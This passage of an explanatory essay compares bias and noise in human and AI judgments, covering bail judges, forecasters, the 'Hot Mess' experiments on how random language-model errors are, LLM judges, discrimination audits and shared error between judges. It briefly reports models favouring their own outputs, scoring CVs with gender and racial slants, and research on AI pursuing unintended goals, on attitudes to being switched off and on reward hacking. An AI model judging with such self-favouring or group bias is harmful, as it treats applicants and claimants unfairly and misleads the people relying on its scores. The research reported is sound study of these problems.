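The two committees' average scores correlated at between 0.55 and 0.59, so more than 40 percent of the variation in one committee's scores was not shared by the other's. Arbuzov calculated that if each committee simply accepted the papers above its cut-off, scores this weakly correlated would produce disagreement rates of 48.1 percent for 2014 and about 49 percent for 2021, close to the real figures. This much disagreement therefore does not require reviewers with opposite tastes. However, the variation that the committees shared does not necessarily reflect quality, since both could overrate papers on the same fashionable topics.

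Forecasting makes it easier to separate bias from noise, because events eventually show who was right. Ville Satopää, Marat Salikhov, Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers did this in *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), using four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Their BIN model divides a group's forecasts into three components:

- *Bias* is the average tendency to put the chance of events too high or too low.
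- *Information* is the variation in the forecasts that tracks what later happens.
- *Noise* is the variation that has nothing to do with what later happens.

Forecasters improved when they received training in probability, when they worked in teams, and when the organisers grouped the best performers together. Roughly half of the improvement came from less noise, and the rest came from less bias and more information. This was surprising because the training was meant largely to correct psychological biases.

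The result concerns improvement, so it doesn't show that half of the forecasters' original error was noise. Noise may have been easier to remove than other kinds of error. Noise in the BIN model is also broader than occasion noise. If one forecaster always gives African elections too high a chance of violence and a colleague always gives them too low a chance, their differences add to the noise even if both would repeat their forecasts exactly.

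### Bail decisions

Decisions this noisy can also be biased, and bail decisions contain plenty of both noise and bias. A judge in New York City decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant can go home before trial, mainly by predicting whether they will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to make the same prediction from the defendant's file.

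Comparing the algorithm with the judges is difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. But cases reach judges more or less by chance, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore took the defendants whom lenient judges released and checked which of them the algorithm would have jailed to match a stricter judge's jailing rate. They estimated that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent without more missed dates.

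Part of the judges' error was noise. Kleinberg and colleagues also built a model to predict the judges' decisions, as Goldberg had done with clinical psychologists. The model did better than the judges. Whatever made a judge depart from the usual pattern, such as mood or the defendant's appearance in court, generally made the decision worse.

Another part of the judges' error was systematic. Later work on the same decisions found that judges gave too much weight to the current charge. They treated high-risk defendants as safe when the charge was minor and low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. Sunstein has called this "current offense bias". Because it makes judges too lenient with some defendants and too harsh with others, it could nearly cancel out over all cases and still be large within each class of defendant.

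In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), David Arnold, Will Dobbie and Peter Hull tested for racial bias in New York City, where white defendants are released more often than Black defendants. That gap could partly reflect different rates of misconduct before trial. Because cases are assigned to judges by chance, they could estimate those rates by working out what would happen under a judge who released nearly everyone. When they compared defendants of different races with the same potential for misconduct, about two thirds of the gap in release rates remained. They found evidence that judges held Black and white defendants to different standards and also used race to predict risk.

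The two bail studies show that a group of professionals can be inconsistent with each other and still share a bias. Neither study divides the judges' total error into bias and noise, so they do not establish which is larger.

### Are AI mistakes scattered?

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025), a security expert and a data scientist, clearly state the belief that AI errors are random. They argue that human mistakes cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, and may well admit to not knowing calculus. They write that language models make mistakes at "seemingly random times, without any clustering around particular topics", and that a model expresses just as much confidence when it is wrong. A company that uses a model to analyse a business problem therefore can't assume that a model which answers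 questions about profit correctly won't make basic errors about money.

Schneier and Sanders give examples but no measurements, and they concede that some model errors look human. Models react to the wording of a question, as people do in opinion polls. They also err systematically by favouring familiar answers such as "America" when a question is about somewhere more obscure, and by sometimes losing track of facts in the middle of long documents.

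Their claim is about scatter across topics, so it does not imply that a model would answer differently on a second attempt. Even across questions, the errors have a pattern. Hägele and colleagues found that models are less accurate on questions they reason about for longer, and that different companies' models tend to reason longest on the same questions. But the difficulty labels people gave the questions poorly predicted how long the models reasoned. Model errors may therefore look random to someone who expects models to err on the questions people find hard.

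### The Hot Mess experiments

Hägele and colleagues made the most direct attempt to measure how much of a model's error is random. They asked whether advanced AI might fail by consistently pursuing a goal its makers did not intend, or by being a "hot mess" whose failures resemble industrial accidents. They treated bias as a sign of the first kind of failure and variance as a sign of the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models on several kinds of task:

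- Two multiple-choice tests, GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge).
- SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the result.
- Questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being switched off.

For GPQA and MMLU, the 30 attempts at each question were three runs with each of 10 sets of example questions. The variance therefore includes the effect of changing the examples, and a user who resubmits exactly the same prompt might see less variance.

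A simple case shows how their measure, error-incoherence, behaves. Suppose a model passes a task in a fraction p of its attempts, with a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0. Its average score is p, and the correct score is 1, so

- mean squared error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error-incoherence = variance / error = p

On a single pass-or-fail task, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a model that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. Over a set of these tasks, error-incoherence cannot be higher than the overall pass rate. It equals that rate only if every task has the same pass rate, and it is zero if the model always passes some tasks and always fails the others. Multiple-choice questions leave more room for variance because the wrong answers can also differ from each other.

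The clearest result from Hägele and colleagues was that every model's error-incoherence was higher on questions it reasoned about for longer. In SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the models took. On questions they answered quickly, the models more often made the same mistake each time.

Long reasoning might only be a sign of a hard question, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer attempts had similar accuracy to the shorter ones but were considerably less consistent. However, setting a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for most models.

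The effect of model size on the randomness of errors depended on how hard the questions were. In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, fell with size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions it stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. Bias and variance both shrank as the models grew, bias at about the same rate on easy and hard questions, but variance much more slowly on the hard ones.

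In a further experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. The surface was a four-dimensional bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. The models learned from 20,000 paths that a real optimizer had taken. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, adding each predicted step to its position.

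Larger models ended up closer to the bottom, and their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. But these models always chose the most probable next digit, so a second run from the same start would have taken the same path. The variance here is between starting points, so it is closer to stable pattern noise than to occasion noise.

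### Criticisms and limits

RobertM objects in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* that error-incoherence, the share of error that is random, doesn't measure how much error there is. A model that fails one time in a thousand on every task would have an error-incoherence of 0.999, although it is almost always right. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as perfectly coherent. He also disputes the paper's emphasis on larger models becoming less coherent, because in most of the experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For the Gemma3 models on MMLU, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

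A reply on behalf of the research team accepted some of this, agreeing that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggesting "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact name. In their summary of the work, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relation between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result for long tasks their most robust finding.

According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, that finding may come from the questions rather than the models. For many questions, a short, plausible chain of reasoning can support only one or two of the answers, while a longer chain can support more. Longer attempts would then lead to more varied answers no matter who was reasoning. The correlation would still hold, so an agency could still use long reasoning as a warning that a second run may give a different answer. But cutting the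 reasoning short would not necessarily make the model reliable.

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge two other limits. Their method needs a known right answer, so it cannot measure bias in open-ended work. It also assumes that the target is the right one. They divide bias into the model's average departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people intended, and they believe the second was negligible in their tasks. The second would matter for a model that an agency trained to reproduce its caseworkers' past scores. If the caseworkers were 6 points too generous, a model that copied them perfectly would be too generous by the same amount, but its measured error would be zero.

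### Repeated runs of newer models

The Hot Mess experiments used models from 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated the full decomposition on 2026 models. But several newer studies run the same model more than once on the same task, and they find that much of the failure repeats.

METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, has published thousands of agents' runs on such tasks. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of these runs by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that the model either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83 percent of the sets of repeated runs. If the outcomes had been independent, only about 60 percent of the sets would have had the same outcome every time. The 83 percent includes sets in which every run succeeded, so it is not the share of errors that repeat, but it shows that the outcome depends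 more on the task than on chance.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that results changed between runs on 18 percent of 50 tasks for the steadiest model and on 46 percent for Sonnet, the least steady. Sonnet's instability was concentrated in a minority of tasks. On a larger set of 87 tasks, the standard deviation of its score across repeats was 0.007 on the median task and 0.35 on the tasks that varied. The ups and downs cancelled, so the average score over all tasks hardly moved and didn't show the instability.

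On the same task, one AI model may fail only on some runs while another fails every time. On an expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one run and 0.10 on another, while a Doubao model scored 0.10 on all three runs. A second attempt might improve on a bad run by the Qwen model, but it would probably not help the Doubao model.

A model that fails twice on the same question may give a different wrong answer each time. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compared the wrong answers of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5, that had to follow a winding path in an image and list eight colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong list in 42 to 74 percent of cases, depending on the model. There are so many possible lists that chance could hardly account for this.

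Long tasks complicate Hägele and colleagues' account. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), GPT-5 models carried out tasks of four lengths in a physical or simulated setting.

| Task length | Average success | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 6 points |
| Second | 41% | 17 points |
| Third | 26% | 23 points |
| Longest | 7% | 6 points |

The runs differed most on tasks of middle length. On the longest tasks the models almost always failed, so if we score only success and failure, at most about 7 percent of the error there can be variance. But the models may have failed in a different way each time, and we would not see that in such a score. Whether errors on long tasks count as random therefore depends partly on how finely we measure the result.

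Zhao tested directly whether length causes errors. He gave the Qwen3-8B model 100 chains of simple arithmetic, in which each result feeds into the next step, and ran each chain eight times. The model got every step of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. The steps' difficulty cannot explain this drop, most of which came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. Zhao did not separate bias from variance, but he mentions a pilot with the Tower of Hanoi puzzle in which the failures concentrated on one systematic error.

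Accuracy and consistency also improve at different speeds. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. One component of their reliability score is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is again the fraction of attempts that succeed. It is 0 for a task the model passes half the time and 1 for a task it always passes or always fails, so a model can score well on this component while repeating all its errors.

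### Where models lean

Some of the errors that models repeat are also in the same direction across many cases, especially when models evaluate text written by people or other models.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues asked models to choose the better of two answers. The models tended to favour answers in a particular position, longer answers and, in some cases, their own answers. Showing each pair in both orders cancels the preference for position, as Arbuzov notes, but not the preference for length, which still gives every wordy applicant an advantage.

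Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that language models rated their own summaries above those of others, although people judged them equally good. If an agency used one model both to draft its rulings and to check them, the model could favor its own drafts in the same way.

*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that models that score other models' answers give higher scores to answers in languages with less training data. In three such models, language alone accounted for between 0.7 and 5.5 percent of the variation in scores. This share is small, but the effect systematically favours some languages over others.

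Some language models have shown a systematic bias when scoring job applicants. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2025), Jiafu An and colleagues had five models score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned names. Among candidates with similar qualifications, women received higher scores than men, and Black men received lower scores than white men. These gaps changed the chance of being hired by around 1 to 3 percentage points, and the pattern was consistent across types of job.

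A model's slant in legal decisions can differ from that of human judges. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment (*Judge AI*, 2025). They varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether the defendant was sympathetic. The human judges responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, while GPT-4o did the reverse. Which was biased depends on what a judge is supposed to do, but GPT-4o's preference was clearly not random.

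In other cases, people and language models have similar biases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared how language models and human forecasters erred on different categories of question. The models' pattern of bias correlated at 0.87 with that of people who had made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, probably because the models learned from the same news and public debate as the forecasters. If a person and a model had picked up the same error from those sources, the model could confirm the person's mistake, and neither would be a good check on the other.

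Some apparent bias is instability. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) made small surface changes to texts, such as adding informal filler words, and counted how often a model's verdict flipped. With informal fillers, GPT changed its verdict about 2 percent of the time and Llama about 12 percent. Llama ran without random sampling, so it would have given an unchanged text the same verdict every time. An auditor who tests for bias by rewriting texts may mistake such flips for bias against people who write that way.

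The choice of model adds another kind of variation. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), models from seven providers scored the same texts, much as the underwriters priced the same policies. On average only 34.4 percent of the variation in scores reflected differences between the texts, although for sentiment it was 74 percent. The rest came from some models scoring higher overall and from models reacting differently to particular texts, along with ordinary noise. (Where models do agree, they may share an error.)

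The table shows which kind of error stands out in each setting. The studies use different measures, so the rows can't be used to rank people against models.

| Who | Task | Main error found | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters and claims adjusters | Pricing identical cases | Noise between people; bias not measured | strategy+business |
| Conference committees | Accepting papers | Noise between committees; shared preferences not measured | Arbuzov |
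| Forecasters | World events | Noise, judging by what improved | Satopää and colleagues |
| Bail judges | Release before trial | Both, including a racial slant | Kleinberg and colleagues; Arnold, Dobbie and Hull |
| Language models | Questions needing little reasoning | More repeatable error than on long ones | Hägele and colleagues |
| Language models | Questions needing long reasoning | A growing share of variance | Hägele and colleagues |
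| Language models | Tasks far beyond their ability | Repeated failure | *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* |
| Language models | Judging texts and applicants | Bias towards length, own text, language or group | Zheng and colleagues; An and colleagues; *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* |

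## How each kind of error is detected

An organisation can measure noise by comparing two judgments of the same case, even if nobody knows the right answer. To measure bias, it needs an *anchor*, a measure of the right answer obtained independently of the judges.

In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein illustrate the difference with a shooting range. From behind the targets, you can see the bullet holes but not the bull's-eye. You can tell at once which teams' shots are scattered, but not whether a tight cluster is on the bull's-eye or well to one side of it.

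In a study of United States asylum cases randomly assigned to judges, one judge admitted 5 percent of applicants and another admitted 88 percent. Random assignment should have given the two judges similar applicants, so the gap is mostly level noise, and we can see it without knowing who deserved asylum. But we can't tell from these figures whether the first judge was too harsh or the second too lenient.

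### Why noise is easier to measure but harder to notice

Kahneman told Nesterak that people can recognise bias in a single decision, as when an employer rejects a woman because she is a woman, but can never identify noise in a particular judgment. This seems to contradict the shooting range example, where noise was easier to see than bias.

The hiring example involves psychological bias. We recognise it because we know, or think we know, the employer's reason, and a reason can come to light in a single decision. But a single decision can't reveal statistical bias or noise. If a caseworker gives 56 points to a claimant who deserves 50, the extra 6 points could come from the caseworker's usual generosity or from a passing mood. Likewise, we can't tell from one woman's rejection how biased the employer's decisions are on average.

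Noise is therefore easier to measure than bias but harder to suspect. Shots clustered to the left of a target suggest a cause, such as a bent gunsight, but scattered shots suggest no particular cause. An organisation that gives each file to only one person also has no second judgment to compare with the first, so it can't see the noise. This may be why executives expected far less noise than the insurance audit found. Kahneman told The Conversation that people tend not to discuss noise because they can find it only in statistics.

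The same applies to a language model. An official who submits each file only once sees one confident answer, with no sign that a second run would have given a different one.

### How many cases it takes

An agency can measure a model's noise with few cases and without knowing any of the correct answers. Suppose it has the model score 50 files twice. If the variation is roughly bell-shaped, the differences between each file's two scores give the size of the occasion noise with a standard error of about 10 percent.

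Finding a bias takes more. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ, the average of n errors has a standard error of σ/√n. By the usual convention, a researcher reports a bias when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance in 5 percent of samples if there were no bias. For an 80 percent chance of passing that threshold, the true bias b must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting b = 2.80σ/√n and solving for n gives

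n ≈ 7.85 σ²/b²

With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a bias of 2 points takes about 196 cases with known answers. Halving the bias quadruples the number of cases needed, so detecting a bias of 1 point takes about 785.

The formula also shows that noise makes bias harder to find. The caseworker in the opening example has a bias of 6 and a noise of 4, so a handful of investigated claims would reveal her generosity. The model has a bias of 1 and a noise of 8, so finding its bias would take about 500. Rerunning the model helps if part of its noise is occasion noise. If that part makes up half of the variance, averaging ten runs on each claim lowers the number of claims needed to about 276. More runs would lower it only slightly further, because the rest of the noise varies from claim to claim and rerunning does not average it out.

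The agency often wants to know whether it treats two groups differently. It must then estimate two averages, which takes four times as many cases in total as estimating one. Finding a 2-point gap between groups, with a σ of 10, takes about 785 claims, half from each group. Each claim needs its own anchor, which for a disability agency means a long investigation.

### Fictitious applicants

Researchers who study human decisions seldom have many cases with known correct answers, so they rely on substitutes, such as the principle that a particular detail should not affect a decision. For example, a company should not prefer one of two equivalent applications because of the applicant's name, and researchers can know this without knowing which applicants the company should call back.

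Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) used this principle in the largest test of its kind, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. They sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to entry-level jobs at 108 large companies, choosing up to 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Every job received four pairs of applications. In each pair, one application had a distinctively Black name and the other had a distinctively white name.

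Employers contacted 24 percent of the applicants within 30 days. The rate was 2.1 percentage points lower for applicants with Black names. By the formula above, about 13,000 applications would usually be enough to detect an average gap of this size. Kline and colleagues sent many more because they also wanted to know which companies were responsible. They identified 23 that discriminated against Black applicants, with an expected 5 percent of those identifications being wrong.

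Their results for men and women show that an average can hide bias at individual companies. Across all companies, men and women were about equally likely to get a call. But some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points.

Paired applications cannot test every kind of decision, since a researcher cannot send a fictitious defendant to a bail hearing. They also miss bias that comes from a rule applied equally to everyone. In the 1960s, the Duke Power Company required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees although the diploma had little to do with how well people did the work. Under this rule, two candidates who differed only in race would have received the same treatment.

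### The outcome test and its flaw

Another approach, the *benchmark test*, uses records of real decisions to compare how often a bank approves applicants from different groups. But if the rates differ, the cause may be a real difference in creditworthiness that the researcher cannot observe.

The economist Gary Becker therefore proposed the *outcome test*, which checks decisions against what happens afterward. If Black borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank has presumably held Black applicants to a higher standard. The logic is reversed for police searches. If officers find contraband less often when they search one group, they have presumably searched that group on weaker suspicion.

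The outcome test can indicate discrimination where there is none. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, give an example in which police can easily distinguish two types of driver in each group. White drivers have either a 1 percent or a 75 percent chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1 percent or a 50 percent chance. The police search everyone whose chance is at least 10 percent, regardless of race. Searches of white drivers succeed 75 percent of the time and searches of Black drivers 50 percent, so the test wrongly suggests that police searched Black drivers at a lower threshold.

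To compare thresholds, a researcher would need the success rate of searches just above the threshold, but the test uses the average success rate of all searches. That average also depends on how suspicious the other searched drivers were. Economists call this problem *infra-marginality*.

The outcome test can even identify the wrong group as the target of bias. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations in which the police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 and 44 percent of those searches. The police apply a lower threshold to red drivers in one situation and to blue drivers in the other, so the search and success rates can't show which group faces the lower threshold. Simoiu and colleagues then estimated the thresholds with a statistical model of 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test can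 mislead in practice too. But their estimates depend on the shape they assumed for the distribution of suspicion.

Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, suggest the simpler repair of concluding that there is discrimination only if both tests indicate it. For loans, the group must have a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate among those approved. They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group's share of the applicants with a given chance of repaying steadily rises, or steadily falls, as that chance increases.

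Roughly, this condition means that lenders find members of each group about equally hard to judge. It fails in Simoiu and colleagues' second situation, where the police can distinguish guilty from innocent more easily among blue drivers, and both tests give the wrong result. Gaebler and Goel found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law students, bail and policing. When they applied the combined test to 2.8 million police stops in California, it indicated widespread discrimination in searches of Black and Hispanic people.

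### Outcomes that nobody sees

Repayment records exist only for people who received a loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affects employers, who see how well applicants perform only if they hire them, and courts, which see who misses a trial date only among the defendants they release.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem as a student, when he advised a company that made small loans. Its loan officers had approved some applicants whom a model would have refused, and the repayment records showed whether the officers had been too lenient. But the data could not show whether they had been too harsh, because there were no repayment records for applicants whom they had refused and the model would have approved.

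D'Amour was commenting on work by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, who calculated how much such data can establish. Suppose a model would approve 100 applicants whom the officers refused. Without further assumptions, anywhere from none to all of those 100 might have defaulted, so the estimate of the model's performance must cover that whole range. A trial that randomizes which cases officers judge with the model's advice and which without it can measure how much the advice changes the quality of their decisions, but it still gives only upper and lower limits for the model's performance on its own.

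A researcher might try to fill the gap by assuming that refused applicants would have behaved like approved ones with similar files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) explains that the problem is worse when the decision-maker has seen something that is not in the file. The refused applicants may then differ from the approved ones in ways that were never recorded.

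*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) identifies another gap. If every loan officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, the repayment data contains no such applicants, so it can't show whether the officers all made the same error.

Randomly assigning cases to judges partly solves this problem, and Arnold and colleagues relied on it in their study of bail in New York. No judge there released nearly everyone, so they estimated each racial group's true rate of misconduct by extrapolating from the most lenient judges. By their most conservative estimate, 87 percent of judges released Black and white defendants at different rates even when the defendants had the same potential for misconduct.

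A benefits agency can check its refusals more easily than a court can. It can investigate a random sample of the claims it refused to learn which ones were correctly refused, without releasing anyone or lending money.

### Rerunning a model

D'Amour points out that users can rerun an AI system on old cases and usually know exactly what information it received. Neither is true of a loan officer. Once she has decided a case with a model's advice, nobody can find out what she would have decided without it.

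An auditor can therefore test a model far more thoroughly than she can test a person. She can submit a file twice with only the name changed, and repeat this for thousands of files. Because each file is compared with itself, most of the differences between files don't affect the result. If changing the name shifts the score by 2 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4 across files, about 31 files are enough to detect the shift. In the earlier example, comparing the errors on two groups of real claims took 785 claims, all with known answers.

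Kline and colleagues needed a nationwide experiment to send 83,000 applications, and they sent no more than eight to any one job. A recruiter who received even a few dozen nearly identical CVs would become suspicious. By contrast, An and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 CVs.

An auditor can change one detail in a file, such as the claimant's name, and see whether the model's score changes. This makes some biases much easier to find in a model than in a person, though no less harmful. The auditor will find only the biases she thinks to test for. Changing the name will not reveal that a model scores every claimant 6 points too high, and if two versions of a file get different scores, the difference does not show which score is correct. She should also make trivial changes to the wording, to tell bias apart from a general sensitivity to phrasing.

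### Errors that every judge makes

An agency without an anchor can compare its judges with each other, but this has limits. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) explains that if two judges disagree about whether a piece of work is correct, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which, whereas judges who agree may both be right or both be wrong.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no statistical method can overcome this limit. Suppose the caseworker and the model both give 60 to one claim and 40 to another. Those scores may be correct, or both claims may deserve 50 and something in the files may have misled both judges in the same way, raising the first score by 10 points and lowering the second by 10. The agency would see the same four scores in either case.

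The general argument takes one line. Write judge j's score as r<sub>j</sub> = q + e<sub>j</sub>, where q is the correct score and e<sub>j</sub> is the judge's error. For any quantity h,

r<sub>j</sub> = (q + h) + (e<sub>j</sub> − h)

Each judge's score is the correct score plus that judge's error, so adding h to the correct score and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Therefore, no calculation that uses only the scores can reveal an error that all the judges share, however many judges there are. Disagreement between judges measures only the part of their error that differs between them.

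### Two anchors

An error-free external anchor would remove the ambiguity, but real anchors contain errors. If the anchor is off by η, an auditor who subtracts the anchor from judge j's score gets e<sub>j</sub> − η instead of the judge's actual error, e<sub>j</sub>. The same η enters every judge's measured error, so the auditor can't distinguish a mistake in the anchor from an error that all the judges share.

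Afrin and Shihab's remedy is to use two anchors, with errors η₁ and η₂. For the judges' average error e, the auditor multiplies the error measured against one anchor by the error measured against the other:

(e − η₁)(e − η₂) = e² − eη₁ − eη₂ + η₁η₂

If the three errors are independent and average zero, the last three terms average zero as well, which leaves the variance of e. Suppose that this variance is 25 and that each anchor's error has a variance of 16. A single anchor would give 41, and the pair gives 25. (A constant error needs separate treatment, since this calculation measures only the part that varies from case to case.)

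The method depends on the anchors being independent of each other and of the judges. An agency might use a long investigation as one anchor and a later medical examination as the other. But if the investigator has read the caseworker's notes, the first anchor may contain some of the caseworker's errors. Afrin and Shihab consider the method most credible when the anchors work in different ways, for example when one is an exact check of the answer and the other is a separate AI judge.

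Afrin and Shihab's method worked in their simulations but was of little use on real data. The rankings of two AI judges from different model families, which might have served as anchors, had a correlation of 0.42 on answers to school maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to favour opposite answers. Afrin and Shihab also used two anchors, one of them an exact check, to put an upper limit on the variance of a panel's error on maths problems. With 80 pairs of answers, the estimate was about 0.017 and the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, which made the limit uninformative. They calculate that a useful limit would take around 100,000 pairs.

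According to *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor–Judge Error Correlation* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an auditor with at least two judges and two anchors can detect that an anchor shares the judges' error if a single common factor accounts for everything the judges' errors have in common. Sunkavalli tested this assumption on two real panels, one of human raters and one of language models from six providers, and neither passed. The method also cannot detect an error that affects judges and anchors equally, because it counts that error as part of the correct answer.

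### What agreement conceals

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models make the same mistake. They define *false agreement* as the share of false claims that both models accept as true. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares that each accepts on its own, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

FA = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

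The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. The formula holds for any two judges. Suppose a caseworker accepts 10 percent of false claims and a model accepts 5 percent. With independent errors, 0.5 percent of false claims would get past both. With a correlation of 0.3, about 2.5 percent would, so the caseworker would miss about half of the model's wrong approvals.

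Calculating these quantities requires known answers. Gorbett and colleagues avoid this requirement by pairing each claim with its complement, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If both models accept both claims, they must have made the same error, and the auditor can see this without working out which claim is true. The share of pairs on which this happens is called the *consistency floor* because the rate of false agreement cannot be lower.

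The floor is consistent with Afrin and Shihab's limit because it uses a fact that is not in the verdicts, that exactly one claim in each pair is true. But it misses what Gorbett and colleagues call a shared flip, in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Suppose two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, false agreement is 10 percent and the floor is 6 percent. If the other four are shared flips, the verdicts on them look the same as when both models are right.

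Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of claims, ranging from short factual statements to statements about whether a film review was favourable. They read each model's verdict from its output, using the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true. They also read it with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to recognise true claims from the model's internal activity. The models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length.

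The outputs tended strongly towards "Yes", and pairs of models accepted the same false claim 30.2 percent of the time. Gorbett and colleagues then raised the threshold for acceptance until each model accepted as many claims as its probe did. False agreement fell to 13.3 percent for outputs, compared with 9.1 percent for one type of probe. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the outputs' errors (0.28 against 0.25).

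Four of the datasets allowed complementary claims. The table gives the share of false agreement that the consistency floor could prove on each.

| Claims | Outputs as given | Outputs with fewer "Yes" answers | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual statements | 98% | 78% | 77% |
| Answers to questions about a passage | 74% | 33% | 5% |
| Whether one statement follows from another | 71% | 30% | 21% |
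| Whether a film review is favourable | 85% | 45% | 34% |

The floor detected most of the shared errors when the models leaned towards "Yes", since such models often accept both claims in a pair. It detected far fewer with more balanced judges. In the questions about a passage, 73 percent of the probes' false agreements were shared flips. Training a judge to be consistent can therefore make its remaining errors harder to detect. A caseworker who sees both versions of a claim will also tend to answer consistently, so the floor would probably reveal little about the errors she shares with a model.

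On three of the datasets, after the correction for "Yes" answers, 8 to 37 percent of what two models both accepted was false. The lower bound on this share, calculated without known answers, was only 2 to 11 percent.

Choosing a checker from another model family did little to reduce false agreement. With the first type of probe, the average error correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With a second type, false agreement was slightly higher across families. About half of false agreement came from the first term of the formula, which depends only on how often each model errs. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so the agency would have to measure the pair it plans to use.

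Gorbett and colleagues also tried to identify individual claims that two models both got wrong. One method takes the claims both models accepted and ranks them by how unsure the less certain probe was. Among the most uncertain tenth, 23 percent were false, compared with 10 percent in a random selection. Detectors trained on known answers did well on similar data but much worse on new datasets. A more accurate probe found shared errors better than any detector designed for the purpose.

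An agency that investigates only the claims on which its caseworker and its model disagree will never find the claims that both got wrong. To find those, it also has to investigate a random sample of the claims on which they agree. If 2 percent of the approvals they agree on are wrong, a random sample of about 150 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one wrong approval.

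## How each kind of error adds up over many cases

An agency that scores 10,000 claims worries about the total it pays out. Random errors in opposite directions largely cancel in that total, but the error from a bias grows with every claim. Each claimant worries about their own score, and the cancelling doesn't correct errors in it.

### Totals and individuals

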